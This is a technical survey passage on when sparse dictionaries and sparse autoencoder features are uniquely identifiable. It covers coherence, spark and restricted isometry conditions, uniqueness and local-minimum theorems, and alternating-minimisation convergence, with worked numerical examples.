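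For some dictionaries, the low limit set by coherence cannot be raised. *The Sparsity Gap* (Tropp, 2010) gives the example of a signal made of √d equally spaced spikes, which is also a sum of √d sinusoids. A real-valued version fits into four dimensions. Its atoms are the four coordinate axes and four perpendicular vectors whose entries are all ½ or −½. Two of these vectors are ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, −1, 1, −1). Their sum is (1, 0, 1, 0), which is also the sum of the first and third axes, so it has two 2-sparse codes. The dictionary's coherence is ½, which guarantees unique codes only for k = 1, and this example shows that uniqueness fails at k = 2.

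For other dictionaries the coherence is misleading, because a single pair of close atoms determines it. *Improved Sparsity Thresholds Through Dictionary Splitting* (Kuppinger, Durisi and Bölcskei, 2009) reduces this problem by dividing D into two parts and using the coherence of each part as well as of the whole. If the overall coherence is 0.1, the ordinary test requires k below 5.5, but k only has to be below 10 if the atoms within each part are perpendicular to one another. Finding the best division again means searching a huge number of possibilities.

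Another way to avoid the limit is to require uniqueness for almost every code rather than all of them. The subspaces spanned by two sets of k atoms may intersect, and any vector in the intersection has two codes. But randomly chosen weights produce such a vector with probability zero, unless one subspace contains the other. If every k + 1 atoms are independent, different sets of k atoms never span the same subspace, so almost every k-sparse code is unique. This requires a spark of only k + 2. The four atoms in three dimensions meet this weaker condition for k = 2, which is why their ambiguous vectors filled only a few lines.

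Tropp shows that if the coherence is at most 1/√d and k is at most d/3, then for almost every choice of weights, any other code with k atoms includes at least half of the original atoms.

### How close can two codes come?

The spark gives a yes or no, which isn't enough for noisy data. The restricted isometry property (RIP) replaces it with a number. For sparsity level s, the RIP constant $\delta_s$ is the smallest δ for which

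$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for every s-sparse code z. A constant near zero means that D almost preserves the length of sparse codes. Now let z and z′ be two k-sparse codes that both reproduce x to within an error η. Their difference is 2k-sparse and D maps it to a vector of length at most 2η, so

$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2\eta}{\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}}$$

When η = 0 and $\delta_{2k}$ is below one, this reduces to the uniqueness theorem. With noise, it limits how far apart two acceptable codes can be. For unit-length atoms, $\delta_{2k}$ is at most (2k − 1)μ, and requiring that bound to be below one gives the earlier coherence condition.

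A dictionary can have unique codes and still have a very poor RIP constant. For example, two atoms of length one that are one degree apart are not parallel, so every exact code with k = 1 is unique. But their constant $\delta_2$ is 0.99985. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give vectors only 0.017 apart, and an error of half that size can make it impossible to choose between them. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) warn that finding sparse codes is unstable under noise in general. They prove stability only for codes that are sparse enough and dictionaries with favourable structure.

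### From subspaces to atoms

An unknown dictionary has to be inferred from the geometry of the data. All samples with the same support, meaning the same k atoms, lie in the subspace those atoms span. Each atom lies in the subspace of every support that includes it, so one can look for atoms where these subspaces intersect.

Suppose the true atoms are the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) in the plane. Whether samples determine this dictionary depends on k, the number of atoms each sample can combine. If k = 1, three samples, one along each atom, are enough, because any other three-atom dictionary that fits them must have the same three directions. If k = 2, any two non-parallel vectors reproduce every point of the plane exactly, so the third atom can be anything. More samples don't help, because each pair of true atoms spans the whole plane.

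Requiring nonnegative weights rules out some dictionaries in the plane but still leaves more than one. If the samples fill the quadrant between (1, 0) and (0, 1), any two atoms with the quadrant between them fit, including (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1). Only the density of the samples could reveal the atom at (0.6, 0.8), and the uniqueness theorems here don't use density.

In three dimensions, 2-sparse data can determine the dictionary. If the atoms are the three coordinate axes, the samples lie on the three coordinate planes, and each axis is the line where two of the planes meet. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer's proof repeats this step. Two k-dimensional subspaces that share k − 1 atoms intersect in the subspace spanned by those shared atoms. Intersecting these smaller subspaces removes another atom, and so on until only lines are left.

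The spark condition ensures that the subspaces meet nowhere else. Without it, they can also cross along directions that aren't atoms. In the example with four atoms, the plane spanned by the first two crosses the plane spanned by the last two along (1, 1, 0), which is not one of the four atoms.

The samples aren't labeled by support, so a proof must also show that a rival dictionary can't divide them up differently. In the coordinate-plane example, suppose four samples lie on one plane, with no two on the same line through the origin. A rival dictionary with three atoms has three pairs of atoms, which span at most three planes, so at least two of the four samples lie on the same rival plane. Two non-parallel vectors determine a plane, so this rival plane is the original one. The same argument applies to the other two planes, so 12 such samples, four on each plane, always determine the dictionary.

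Three samples on each plane are not always enough to determine a unique dictionary. The nine points of Cohen and Gillis fit two different dictionaries, because the three samples on each plane of one dictionary lie on three different planes of the other.

### How much data do the theorems demand?

The first general theorem for overcomplete dictionaries comes from Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. Besides the spark condition, it makes four demands on the codes:

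- Every sample uses exactly k atoms.
- Every possible set of k atoms occurs as the support of at least k + 1 samples.
- Any k + 1 samples with the same support span k dimensions.
- Any k + 1 samples with different supports span k + 1 dimensions.

Cohen and Gillis's nine-point example has enough samples for this theorem but violates its last condition, because three points on a plane from the alternative dictionary have different supports and span only two dimensions.

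Aharon and colleagues' theorem rules out only rival dictionaries and codes that meet the same conditions as the originals. A training algorithm is not guaranteed to produce a result that meets them. Hillar and Sommer's theorems remove this restriction and allow the rival to be any matrix with m columns, as long as its codes are k-sparse.

Uniqueness has been proved in two forms. In the first, if one fixes a dictionary that meets the spark condition and then draws k + 1 random codes for every support, the dictionary is unique with probability one. In the second, a single list of codes, fixed in advance, guarantees uniqueness for every dictionary that meets the spark condition. The second form needs far more samples because its proof must rule out every alternative dictionary by counting, without relying on randomness.

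Hillar and Sommer also treat supports drawn at random. They state that (k + 1)/β samples for each possible support are enough to keep the failure probability at or below β. This is false for some β. With k = 1, m = 100 and β = ½, the formula gives 400 samples, but 400 random draws from 100 atoms miss at least one atom about five times in six. The formula is safer for small β, which is the case they had in mind.

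All of these results require every possible support to occur. For m = 100 and k = 10 there are about 17 trillion supports, and no real data set contains them all. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, found that a much smaller collection of supports is enough if it has what they call the singleton intersection property, which holds when each atom is the only one common to all the supports that contain it. Their theorem also requires every atom to appear in the same number of supports, r.

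We can build one such collection by arranging the atoms in a ring and taking every run of k neighbours as a support. This gives m supports, with r = k. If m = k², we can instead arrange the atoms in a square grid and use its rows and columns as supports. Each atom is the only one shared by its row and column, so 2k supports are enough and r = 2. With 100 atoms and k = 10, this takes 20 supports instead of all 17 trillion possible ones.

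The table compares the sample counts, with T for the number of possible supports, which is "m choose k".

| Theorem | Supports that must occur | Samples | m = 3, k = 2 | m = 9, k = 3 | m = 100, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | All T | (k + 1)T | 9 | 336 | $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | All T | (k + 1)T | 9 | 336 | $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Hillar and Sommer, codes fixed in advance | All T | kT² | 18 | 21,168 | $3.0 \times 10^{27}$ |
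| Garfinkle and Hillar, ring | m | m((k − 1)T + 1) | 12 | 1,521 | $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, grid | 2k | 2k((k − 1)T + 1) | – | 1,014 | $3.1 \times 10^{15}$ |

The last two counts are still enormous, even though the supports are few, because of the same counting argument. A rival dictionary may spread the samples from one true support over all T of its own supports, and the theorem needs k of those samples to fall in the same one. If we could assume that the rival also uses relatively few supports, the number of samples needed would grow only polynomially with m and k.

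These counts are sufficient, but nobody knows how many samples are necessary. For three atoms, 12 is the best possible guarantee for arbitrary samples, since the example with nine points has three on each plane. Fewer random samples are usually enough. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations on small collections, the probability of success approached one with a small fraction of the guaranteed number of samples. Hillar and Sommer also cite experiments that needed less data than their bounds. The huge counts are therefore weak evidence that real datasets are too small, but they mean the theorems can't be used to certify a dictionary of any realistic size.

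### Noise, spare atoms and dependent atoms

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also allows for noise. Let ε be the largest distance between the reconstructions that the true dictionary and a rival give for the same sample. If both fit the noisy data to within η, then ε is at most 2η. When m is correct and ε is below a certain threshold, one can reorder and rescale the rival's atoms so that

$$\|a_j - b_j\| \le C\varepsilon \quad\text{for every atom } j$$

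The error in the atoms is therefore at most C times the error in the fit. For k = 1, the constant C is one over the smallest weight. The earlier vector (1.2, 1.7), for example, is twice the atom (0.6, 0.8) plus noise of (0, 0.1). A rival dictionary that fits the noisy vector exactly could contain the atom (0.6, 0.85), which is off by 0.05, half the noise, because the weight is 2.

For larger k, the constant depends on the angles at which the subspaces cross and on how well the samples spread out within each one. The guarantee is modest even in a very favourable case. If the atoms are the three coordinate axes and each coordinate plane has four unit-length samples spaced 45 degrees apart, Garfinkle and Hillar's formulas give C ≈ 7.8 and a threshold of ε ≈ 0.09. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing once two reconstructions of a sample can differ by more than about 9 percent of its length.

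The guarantee needs some threshold on the error. Garfinkle and Hillar show this with perpendicular atoms and k = 1, where each sample is one of the atoms. A rival dictionary can replace the first two atoms with a single one halfway between them and set its other column to zero. It reproduces those two samples with an error of 0.71 each and all the others exactly, but it contains neither of the two original atoms. The theorem's threshold in this case is also 0.71, so it could not be any higher.

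The theorem also covers rivals with too many atoms, which matters because nobody knows the true number of features in a real model. If the rival has $\bar m$ atoms instead of m, it must still contain good approximations of at least

$$m - (r-1)(\bar m - m)$$

of the true ones, given enough samples. With m = 100, k = 10 and ten spare atoms, the grid guarantees 90 true atoms and the ring only 10. Atoms that appear in fewer supports are easier to guarantee, because a spare atom can disturb fewer of them.

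For k above 1, every atom has to appear in at least two supports, so r is at least 2 and the theorem guarantees nothing about a rival dictionary with twice the true number of atoms. The synthetic experiment of Song and colleagues, with 80 features and 160 atoms, is exactly at this limit, yet their SAEs recovered the features well. The theorem's guarantee has to hold for even the worst rival that fits the data, and training evidently found a much better one.

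Garfinkle and Hillar recover some dictionaries that fail the spark condition. They only need the atoms in any two supports that occur in the data to be linearly independent when taken together. Their example has six atoms in five dimensions: the five coordinate axes and the sum of the first, third and fifth. Atoms 1, 3, 5 and 6 are dependent, so the spark is 4 and the condition fails for k = 2. But if the supports are neighbouring pairs in a ring, no two supports combine to give those four atoms, and enough data determine the dictionary.

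The codes are not always unique if weights can be negative. The sum of atoms 1 and 3 equals atom 6 minus atom 5, so a vector with this value has two 2-sparse codes. Nonnegative weights remove this ambiguity. The only linear dependence among the six atoms has three weights of one sign and one of the other, so it can't give a vector two nonnegative 2-sparse codes. Failing the classical spark condition therefore doesn't prove that an SAE's dictionary or codes are ambiguous.

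### Why passing the spark test proves little

Almost every matrix with d at least 2k passes the test. A set of 2k columns is independent exactly when at least one of the determinants formed from 2k of its rows is nonzero, which is the same as the sum of their squares being nonzero. Multiplying these sums for all sets of 2k columns gives a polynomial in the entries of D that equals zero exactly when D fails. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, so one matrix that passes proves that almost all do. An example is a matrix with columns (1, t, t², …), with a different value of t in each column.

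"Almost every" refers to matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution, but training doesn't produce atoms this way. For example, a single pair of opposite atoms in an SAE reduces the spark to 2.

Checking a particular matrix is much harder. Garfinkle and Hillar cite a proof that deciding whether a matrix meets the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all matrices, and few computer scientists expect to find one. For m = 400 and k = 6, a direct search would check about $3 \times 10^{22}$ sets of 12 columns. Computing the coherence of the same dictionary takes only 79,800 inner products, but it confirms the spark condition only if every cosine is below 1/11.

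This also limits a practical use that Garfinkle and Hillar suggest for their theorem, which is to check after training whether the learned dictionary and codes meet its assumptions. If they do, the solution is unique up to the noise, and there is no need to compare seeds. But in general the check includes the same hard search, and the codes would have to repeat each support a huge number of times.

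Even a dictionary that passes may be useless once there is noise, because moving two parallel atoms very slightly apart can be enough to make a dictionary pass. Suppose we draw 100 atoms at random in the plane and use them one at a time, so that d = 2 and k = 1. With probability one, no two are parallel and the dictionary passes. But the closest pair will typically be about 0.018 degrees apart, so either atom reproduces the other to within 0.03 percent of its length. With more noise than that, the data for the two atoms may look like a single line.

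Near-failures like this are rarer in higher dimensions. Compressed sensing, which Hillar and Sommer draw on, recovers codes accurately when d is at least a constant times k log(m/k). For large m, this can be far more than the 2k dimensions the spark test requires.

The same distinction applies when the dictionary is unknown. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that almost every choice of dictionary and codes gives a stable solution, but "stable" here means only that the constant C is finite. C can be so large that the guarantee fails at any realistic noise level. They also assume the worst possible noise. Random noise in many dimensions may do much less damage, but they leave open how far this would relax the conditions.

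## When is the true dictionary a minimum of the training objective?

The uniqueness theorems concern exact factorisations with at most k nonzero weights per sample, but training minimises a loss. Even when the data admit only one k-sparse dictionary, another dictionary can have a lower loss.

### Fewest nonzeros and lowest L1 cost

Counting nonzero weights is a poor training objective because minimising the count is NP-hard and a little noise can change the count completely. The usual replacement is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, which makes the problem convex for a known dictionary and still finds the correct codes if they are sparse enough. When the dictionary is unknown, minimising the L1 norm can give a different answer from minimising the count.

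For example, let the true atoms be the three coordinate axes and take 15 samples. Three are the axes themselves. The other twelve lie on the coordinate planes, four on each: (1.1, 1, 0), (1, 1.1, 0), (1.2, 1, 0) and (1, 1.2, 0) on the first plane, and the corresponding points on the other two. Four such samples per plane determine the dictionary, so the axes are the only three atoms that reproduce all the data with k = 2. Compare them with three atoms halfway between the axes, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), each scaled to length one:

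| Dictionary | Nonzero weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate axes | 27 | 28.8 |
| Halfway atoms | 45 | 27.2 |

The halfway atoms need all three weights for every sample, but their L1 penalty is lower because each two-atom sample is nearly a multiple of one of them. For example, the L1 penalty for (1, 1, 0) is 2 with the axes as atoms but only 1.41 with a single atom along that vector. Even a perfect solver for the L1 problem would not return the true dictionary here.

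The joint problem in D and z is also non-convex. Reordering the atoms gives $m!$ copies of every solution, or $2^m m!$ if weights can be negative, because the atoms' signs can then be flipped too. Averaging a dictionary with a copy that swaps two atoms makes those two atoms identical, which usually raises the loss a lot. These copies are harmless, but the loss can also have minima that aren't copies of the true dictionary.

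### Local identifiability without noise

Gribonval and Schnass therefore began with a weaker requirement in *Dictionary Identification* (2009). They call a dictionary locally identifiable if it is a local minimum of the L1 cost among dictionaries that have unit-length atoms and reproduce the data exactly. A solver that starts close enough should then find it.

Two atoms are enough to show what makes a dictionary a local minimum. Let their cosine be c, and turn the first atom slightly towards the second, by an amount ε. To keep reproducing the data, the weight $z_1$ must change to $(1+\varepsilon c)z_1$ and $z_2$ to $z_2-\varepsilon z_1$. Where the second atom was inactive, it now needs a small weight, which adds |ε$z_1$| to the cost whichever way the first atom turns. These samples hold the atom in place. Where both atoms are active, the turn may raise or lower the cost, depending on the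 signs of the weights. No small turn in either direction lowers the cost if

$$\Big|\,c\sum |z_1| \;-\sum_{z_2\neq 0} z_1\,\text{sign}(z_2)\Big| \;<\; \sum_{z_2=0}|z_1|$$

If the signs are random, the second sum averages to zero. If the second atom is also active in a fraction p of samples, independently of the first, the condition becomes |c| < 1 − p. The atoms can therefore overlap more when the data are sparser.

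Gribonval and Schnass prove a similar result for any number of atoms, as long as the dictionary is a basis (m = d). Each weight is nonzero with probability p, independently of the others, and follows a Gaussian distribution when it is nonzero. With n samples, the basis is a local minimum with high probability if

$$\max_j \Big(\sum_{i\neq j}\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2\Big)^{1/2} < 1-p-\sqrt{\frac{\pi m}{2n}}$$

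On the order of m log m samples are enough, rather than the combinatorial numbers in the uniqueness theorems. Some samples may use many atoms or even all of them. However, the condition on the atoms is strict. In a random basis of 768 dimensions, the squared cosines between one atom and the other 767 add up to about 1, so the basis usually fails the condition even for very small p. Gribonval and Schnass suspect that the largest single cosine would be a better measure of overlap than the one in their proof.

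The more general condition also applies to the example with 15 samples. For each atom, the weights of the other two sum to (4.3, 4.3) over the samples where it is active. The samples without that atom can offset up to (5.3, 5.3), so the axes are a strict local minimum, even though the halfway atoms give a lower objective. A run that starts near the axes could stay there while a run that starts elsewhere finds a dictionary with a lower objective.

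Their simulations with two atoms in two dimensions gave better results. For typical random data, the only minima were the true basis and its reordered copy, and errors were rare when the cosine was below 1 − p. Gribonval and Schnass hoped to prove this in higher dimensions. Random signs help. If all weights are positive and equal in size, two perpendicular atoms fail the two-atom condition once they occur together in more than half of the samples that use one of them.

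### Noise, overcomplete dictionaries and the penalty weight

With noise, exact reproduction is no longer a sensible requirement. Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach (2012), in *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning*, instead studied the penalised loss

$$\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

and allowed the dictionary to be overcomplete. They proved that, with enough samples and a small enough product of k and the coherence, a local minimum probably exists near the true dictionary. However, their bound on its distance didn't shrink to zero even with unlimited noiseless data, unless the atoms were perpendicular.

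Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, removed this limitation. Their coherence condition adds up the overlaps of one atom with any k others:

$$\max_{|J|\le k}\;\max_{j\notin J}\;\sum_{i\in J}|\langle a_i,a_j\rangle| \;\le\; \tfrac14$$

The penalty weight λ can be at most a quarter of the smallest nonzero weight, so that the penalty doesn't remove atoms that belong in the code. It must also exceed the length of the longest noise vector, or the codes would use extra atoms to fit noise. If the smallest nonzero weight is 0.4, for instance, λ can be at most 0.1, and every noise vector must be shorter than 0.1.

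The distance between dictionaries here is the square root of the summed squared distances between corresponding atoms. Let $\bar\lambda$ be λ divided by the mean size of a nonzero weight. With enough data, the theorem guarantees a local minimum within any radius r that satisfies

$$C_{\min}\bar\lambda < r < C_{\max}\bar\lambda$$

provided the noise is small enough for that r. The constants depend on the dictionary and on the distribution of the weights. A smaller λ therefore brings the minimum closer to the true dictionary, and without noise λ can go to zero, which makes recovery exact. With noise, λ has a lower limit, and so does the radius. For perpendicular atoms $C_{\min}$ is zero, and with unlimited data the minimum lies exactly at the true dictionary, despite the noise.

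Without noise, the number of samples needed grows like dm³. For d = 50 and m = 100 that is 50 million, ignoring constants. The theorem also holds when some samples are outliers unrelated to the dictionary, as long as their total energy is small compared with that of the other samples.

The upper limit on r is never more than 0.15 for the whole dictionary. If two runs ended that close to the true dictionary, their mean matched cosine would be at least 1 − 0.045/m, practically 1. Scores of around 0.8 between SAEs therefore can't come from two runs that ended at different points within one such neighbourhood.

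However, the theorem's constants are too large for it to apply to dictionaries of ordinary size. One of its more favourable examples combines two orthogonal bases with minimal overlap. For this dictionary, the theorem's condition on the weights requires d > 21,000 k², even with the best distribution of weights. With k = 10, that is more than two million dimensions. Gribonval and colleagues expect that a proof based on the restricted isometry property might allow larger k and more overcomplete dictionaries.

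The theorem also assumes that the signs of atoms active together are uncorrelated. Nonnegative codes violate this whenever k is above 1, because all their signs are the same. The weights in the example with 15 samples are also all positive, which is why the halfway atoms add so little to the objective.

The proof shows that the loss is higher at every point on a small sphere around the true dictionary than at the centre. Because the loss is continuous, it must have a minimum somewhere inside the sphere. The proof doesn't rule out any number of other minima outside the sphere, some of them lower. In Jenatton and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, runs from random starting dictionaries did about as well as runs that started at the true dictionary. This suggests that bad minima may be rare on such data, but they left the question open.

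### Too many atoms and noisy data

All of these results assume that the learned dictionary has as many atoms as the true one. If it has more, the true atoms may no longer give the lowest loss. Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Hiding Data Helps* for a loss that uses the best k-sparse code for every sample, with unlimited data and Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate.

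The proof constructs a very wide dictionary whose atoms closely approximate all combinations of two true atoms. A code that uses k of these atoms can therefore approximate a combination of 2k true atoms. The signal needs only k true atoms, so the other k can fit noise, which lowers the loss by an amount of order kσ². As a result, the wide dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, even though its atoms differ from the true atoms by an average squared distance of at least order σ². This still happens when the signal is stronger, although the dictionary may have to be wider.

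The theorem is weaker evidence than it sounds that wide dictionaries fail in practice. When the codes are bounded, the construction needs on the order of m²d atoms, which is four million for d = 100 and m = 200. The guaranteed miss is also small, since σ² is 1/d, or 0.01 in 100 dimensions, when the noise is as long as a signal of length one. And adding the true atoms to the wide dictionary can't raise its loss, because the best code can ignore them. So the theorem shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee recovery, but a slightly wider dictionary could contain the true atoms and fit at least as well.

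The experiments of Chidambaram and colleagues are more worrying, because the problem appeared at ordinary widths. They generated 1,000 samples from 200 true atoms in 100 dimensions, with k = 5 and noise about as large as the signal, and trained dictionaries of 200 to 1,000 atoms. At every width above 200, standard training left the dictionary further from the truth than it started, whether the initial atoms were data samples or included all the true atoms. With a tenth of that noise, even 1,000 atoms recovered the truth almost perfectly, so excess width was harmful only in combination with heavy noise. The small sample probably made things worse, since a dictionary with 1,000 atoms can memorise 1,000 samples.

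Their remedy is masking, in which the algorithm chooses the code from some coordinates of x and computes the error only on the others. If the noise is independent across coordinates, fitting the noise in the first group doesn't help predict the second. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, as the signal grows, the true dictionary's masked loss approaches the lowest possible value. In the noisy experiments, masking recovered the true atoms better, and the advantage grew with width. But the method depends on independent noise. If the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct has structure across coordinates, masking wouldn't stop the atoms from fitting that structure.

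### Spurious minima with a one-step encoder

The analyses so far choose each code with a solver. An SAE also has to learn an encoder, which adds another way for training to go wrong. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies learning the dictionary and encoder together. It assumes that every activation is an exact nonnegative combination of true features, and simplifies the loss by keeping only the inputs on which a single feature is active.

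The simplification is accurate only for extremely sparse data. If each of m features is active with probability at most q/m, the two losses differ by at most q²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input. The theorem allows q up to 1, but at q = 1 the bound is C, which the original loss can't exceed anyway. The bound is informative only when inputs contain far less than one active feature on average.

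For a fixed pattern of which features activate which atoms, the simplified loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed. Tang and colleagues call this property piecewise biconvexity. The loss isn't convex in both together. For example, with one encoder weight e and one decoder weight w, the loss (1 − we)² is zero at (e, w) = (2, ½) and (½, 2), but about 0.32 halfway between them.

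They then show that some solutions have zero loss without recovering any feature. Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with no sparsity penalty has a ReLU encoder with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). A decoder with columns (⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔) reconstructs every nonnegative combination of the features exactly, although neither column is a feature. This solution activates both atoms even when only one feature is present. An L1 penalty would favour the true features in this case, and a TopK constraint with k = 1 would rule this solution out. The ambiguity is therefore a problem mainly when the sparsity constraint is looser than the data require.

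Their spurious minima, by contrast, have a positive loss. In their example with the same two features, one atom responds to both and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while a second atom is dead. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss, as long as the activation pattern stays the same. Tang and colleagues call this a partial minimum and claim that one exists for every pattern in which atoms combine several features, provided an encoder can produce the pattern and each feature activates exactly one atom.

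A partial minimum is easier to escape than a local minimum surrounded by higher loss. In the example, the shared atom can turn gradually towards the first feature without changing the loss, and the dead atom can then learn the second. The example also depends on both features having equal importance in the loss. If the first counts twice as much, each round of fitting the decoder and then the encoder doubles the atom's weight on the first feature relative to the second. No partial minimum with that pattern exists in this case, which is hard to reconcile with the general claim.

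Training looks better on the paper's synthetic benchmark, although the benchmark falls outside the theorem's range because about ten features are active per input. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs had 16,000 atoms. With TopK, 85 percent of the features matched an encoder row with a cosine above 0.95. With ReLU, none did, and the mean best match was 0.205, close to the 0.16 expected by chance. Such a low score suggests that the ReLU training failed altogether, rather than settling on a different but reasonable dictionary.

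On Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues found that resampling dead atoms lowered the final loss. They interpret this as escape from partial minima, but more working atoms would lower the loss anyway.

### What any optimum must satisfy

All of these analyses assume that a true dictionary exists. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) does not make that assumption, and derives conditions that every local minimum must satisfy for any dataset. It uses the same objective as a ReLU SAE, except that an ideal solver replaces the encoder.

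The main condition relates the angles between atoms to when they are active. For two atoms i and j with cosine c, where atom i is inactive on at least some samples, it reduces to

$$\min_{z_j=0} z_i \;\le\; (1-c)\,\bar z_i \;\le\; \max_{z_j=0} z_i$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the average weight of atom i over all samples. In other words, while atom j is off, atom i must still vary enough to include the value in the middle.

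Suppose atom j represents dogs and atom i represents labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so atom i is always zero when atom j is off. The condition then requires c = 1, which would make the atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain one atom for a general concept and another for a special case of it if the two are active together. It can contain one atom for labradors and another for all other dogs, since these are never active at the same time. This explains feature splitting, where a wider SAE replaces a general atom with several specific ones, and feature absorption, where a general atom stops activating on cases that a specific atom covers. If a model represented "dog" and "labrador" as two separate directions, even a perfectly optimised SAE would distort them.

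Similarly, a feature missing from the dictionary can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies enough while each atom is off. A missing "labrador" direction doesn't vary enough while the "dog" atom is off, so the "dog" atom would shift towards it. This condition loosens as λ grows.

Dorrell tested the main condition on SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. None of the 14 million pairs among 3,700 active atoms violated it, nor did any sampled set of up to 100 atoms. Violations did appear on activations from other layers, from French or German text, and from code. But passing is weak evidence that training found an optimum. An atom active on 1 percent of tokens has an average weight across all tokens of only 1 percent of its typical active weight, so almost any activation while the other atom is off satisfies the upper limit. The pairwise test therefore detects little besides near-perfect hierarchies.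 The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so two quite different dictionaries can both pass.

Dorrell also shows that a local minimum is global if no sample has a reconstruction error longer than λ. But a sample that uses two different atoms can't meet this condition. At the optimum, its error must have an inner product of λ with each active atom, which is impossible for an error of length λ or less unless the atoms are identical. Adding an atom can therefore lower the loss whenever a code uses several different atoms.

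If splitting continues to its end, every direction in the data gets its own atom, except for samples too close to the learned offset b to be worth encoding. The conference abstract of *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* describes this as a point where splitting can stop, while the full paper emphasises that splitting continues until then. If the data are concentrated on a few rays from the offset, splitting may end with only a few atoms. In the example with 15 samples and no offset, it ends with 15 atoms and reduces the L1 cost from 28.8 to 21.3. The true axes are among these atoms only because three samples happen to contain a single feature each.

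Real activations seldom share an exact direction, so an SAE with thousands of atoms and a billion training tokens is far from this limit. It has to group many directions under each atom, and different groupings may have almost the same loss. Runs could then disagree even if each reached a good minimum, but Dorrell's conditions don't show how many such minima there are.

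## When does alternating minimisation reach the true dictionary?

Even if the true dictionary is a local minimum of the loss, training may never reach it. Dictionary learning has traditionally relied on alternating minimisation, which updates the codes and the dictionary in turn. Since about 2013, several theorems have shown that this method recovers the true dictionary if the initial dictionary is close enough to it. The theorems differ widely in how close it must be, but none covers a start from random directions.

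### One round by hand

The algorithm starts from a guess for D and repeats three steps:

1. Keep D fixed and find a sparse code for each sample.
2. Keep the codes fixed and choose the D with the smallest squared error.
3. Rescale each atom to length one.

Choosing D is an ordinary least-squares problem. If the columns of X are the samples and the columns of Z are their codes, the solution is

$$D = XZ^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}$$

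For the codes, practical versions use an L1 penalty, a greedy search or a simple threshold.

For example, suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the samples are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Let the first guess be (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1), so that the first atom is 16.3 degrees off and the second is correct. To find a code, we keep the atoms whose inner product with the sample is at least 0.5 in absolute value and fit their weights by least squares:

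| Sample | Weight on first atom | Weight on second atom | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0 | (0.92, 0.27) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | exact |
| (1, 1) | 1.04 | 0.71 | exact |
| (1, −1) | 1.04 | −1.29 | exact |

Only the first sample has an error, which is (0.08, −0.27). The least-squares step adds about a third of this error to the first atom, making it (0.985, 0.193), and a small part to the second, making it (0.005, 0.983). After rescaling, the first atom is 11.1 degrees off and the second is 0.3 degrees off. After another round, the first atom is 7.5 degrees off.

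The angle shrinks by about a third each time because a third of the samples that use the first atom use it alone. Any two atoms that aren't parallel can reproduce the samples (1, 1) and (1, −1) perfectly, so these samples hold the first atom where it is. When k is much smaller than d, samples that combine several atoms also help correct the dictionary, because wrong atoms usually can't reproduce them exactly.

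### A guarantee for good starts

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, proved that this kind of improvement continues all the way to the true dictionary. Their version finds codes by L1 minimisation and then sets small weights to zero. The theorem assumes noiseless data and makes these demands:

- D nearly preserves the length of every 2k-sparse code (an RIP constant below 0.1), and it stretches no vector by more than a constant μ₁ times √(m/d).
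- Each sample uses exactly k atoms, and all sets of k atoms are equally likely.
- The nonzero weights are independent draws from one bounded distribution.
- k is at most a constant times $d^{1/6}$, and the number of samples is at least a constant times m² log m.
- Each starting atom is within 1/(2592k²) of its true atom, up to sign.

With high probability, the bound on the largest error in any atom then halves in every round, so 20 rounds reduce it by a factor of about a million. This is called linear convergence. The theorem also shows that the true dictionary's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the algorithm reaches it, has a radius of at least order 1/k².

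To see why the error shrinks, let D and Z be the true dictionary and codes, and let Ẑ be the estimated codes. The least-squares step multiplies the data by the pseudo-inverse Ẑ⁺, so the new dictionary is

$$X\hat Z^{+} = DZ\hat Z^{+} = D + DE, \qquad E = (Z-\hat Z)\hat Z^{+}$$

Column j of this matrix is the new estimate of atom j:

$$(1+E_{jj})\,a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} E_{ij}\,a_i$$

The term $E_{jj}$ only changes the atom's length, which rescaling corrects. The remaining error comes from the sum, which mixes other atoms into the estimate.

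Agarwal and colleagues bound this sum in two stages. If the current atoms are within ε of the truth, L1 minimisation gives every weight to within 9kε, and the threshold removes any atom that doesn't belong in the code. These errors affect atom j only through the samples that use it. Because the supports are random, those samples use many different other atoms, and each of these contributes only a little to the sum. The error in the new atom is then at most about

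$$23{,}616\,\mu_1\,\frac{k^3}{\sqrt d}\;\varepsilon$$

This is smaller than ε only if k³ is small compared with √d, which is where the limit of $d^{1/6}$ comes from.

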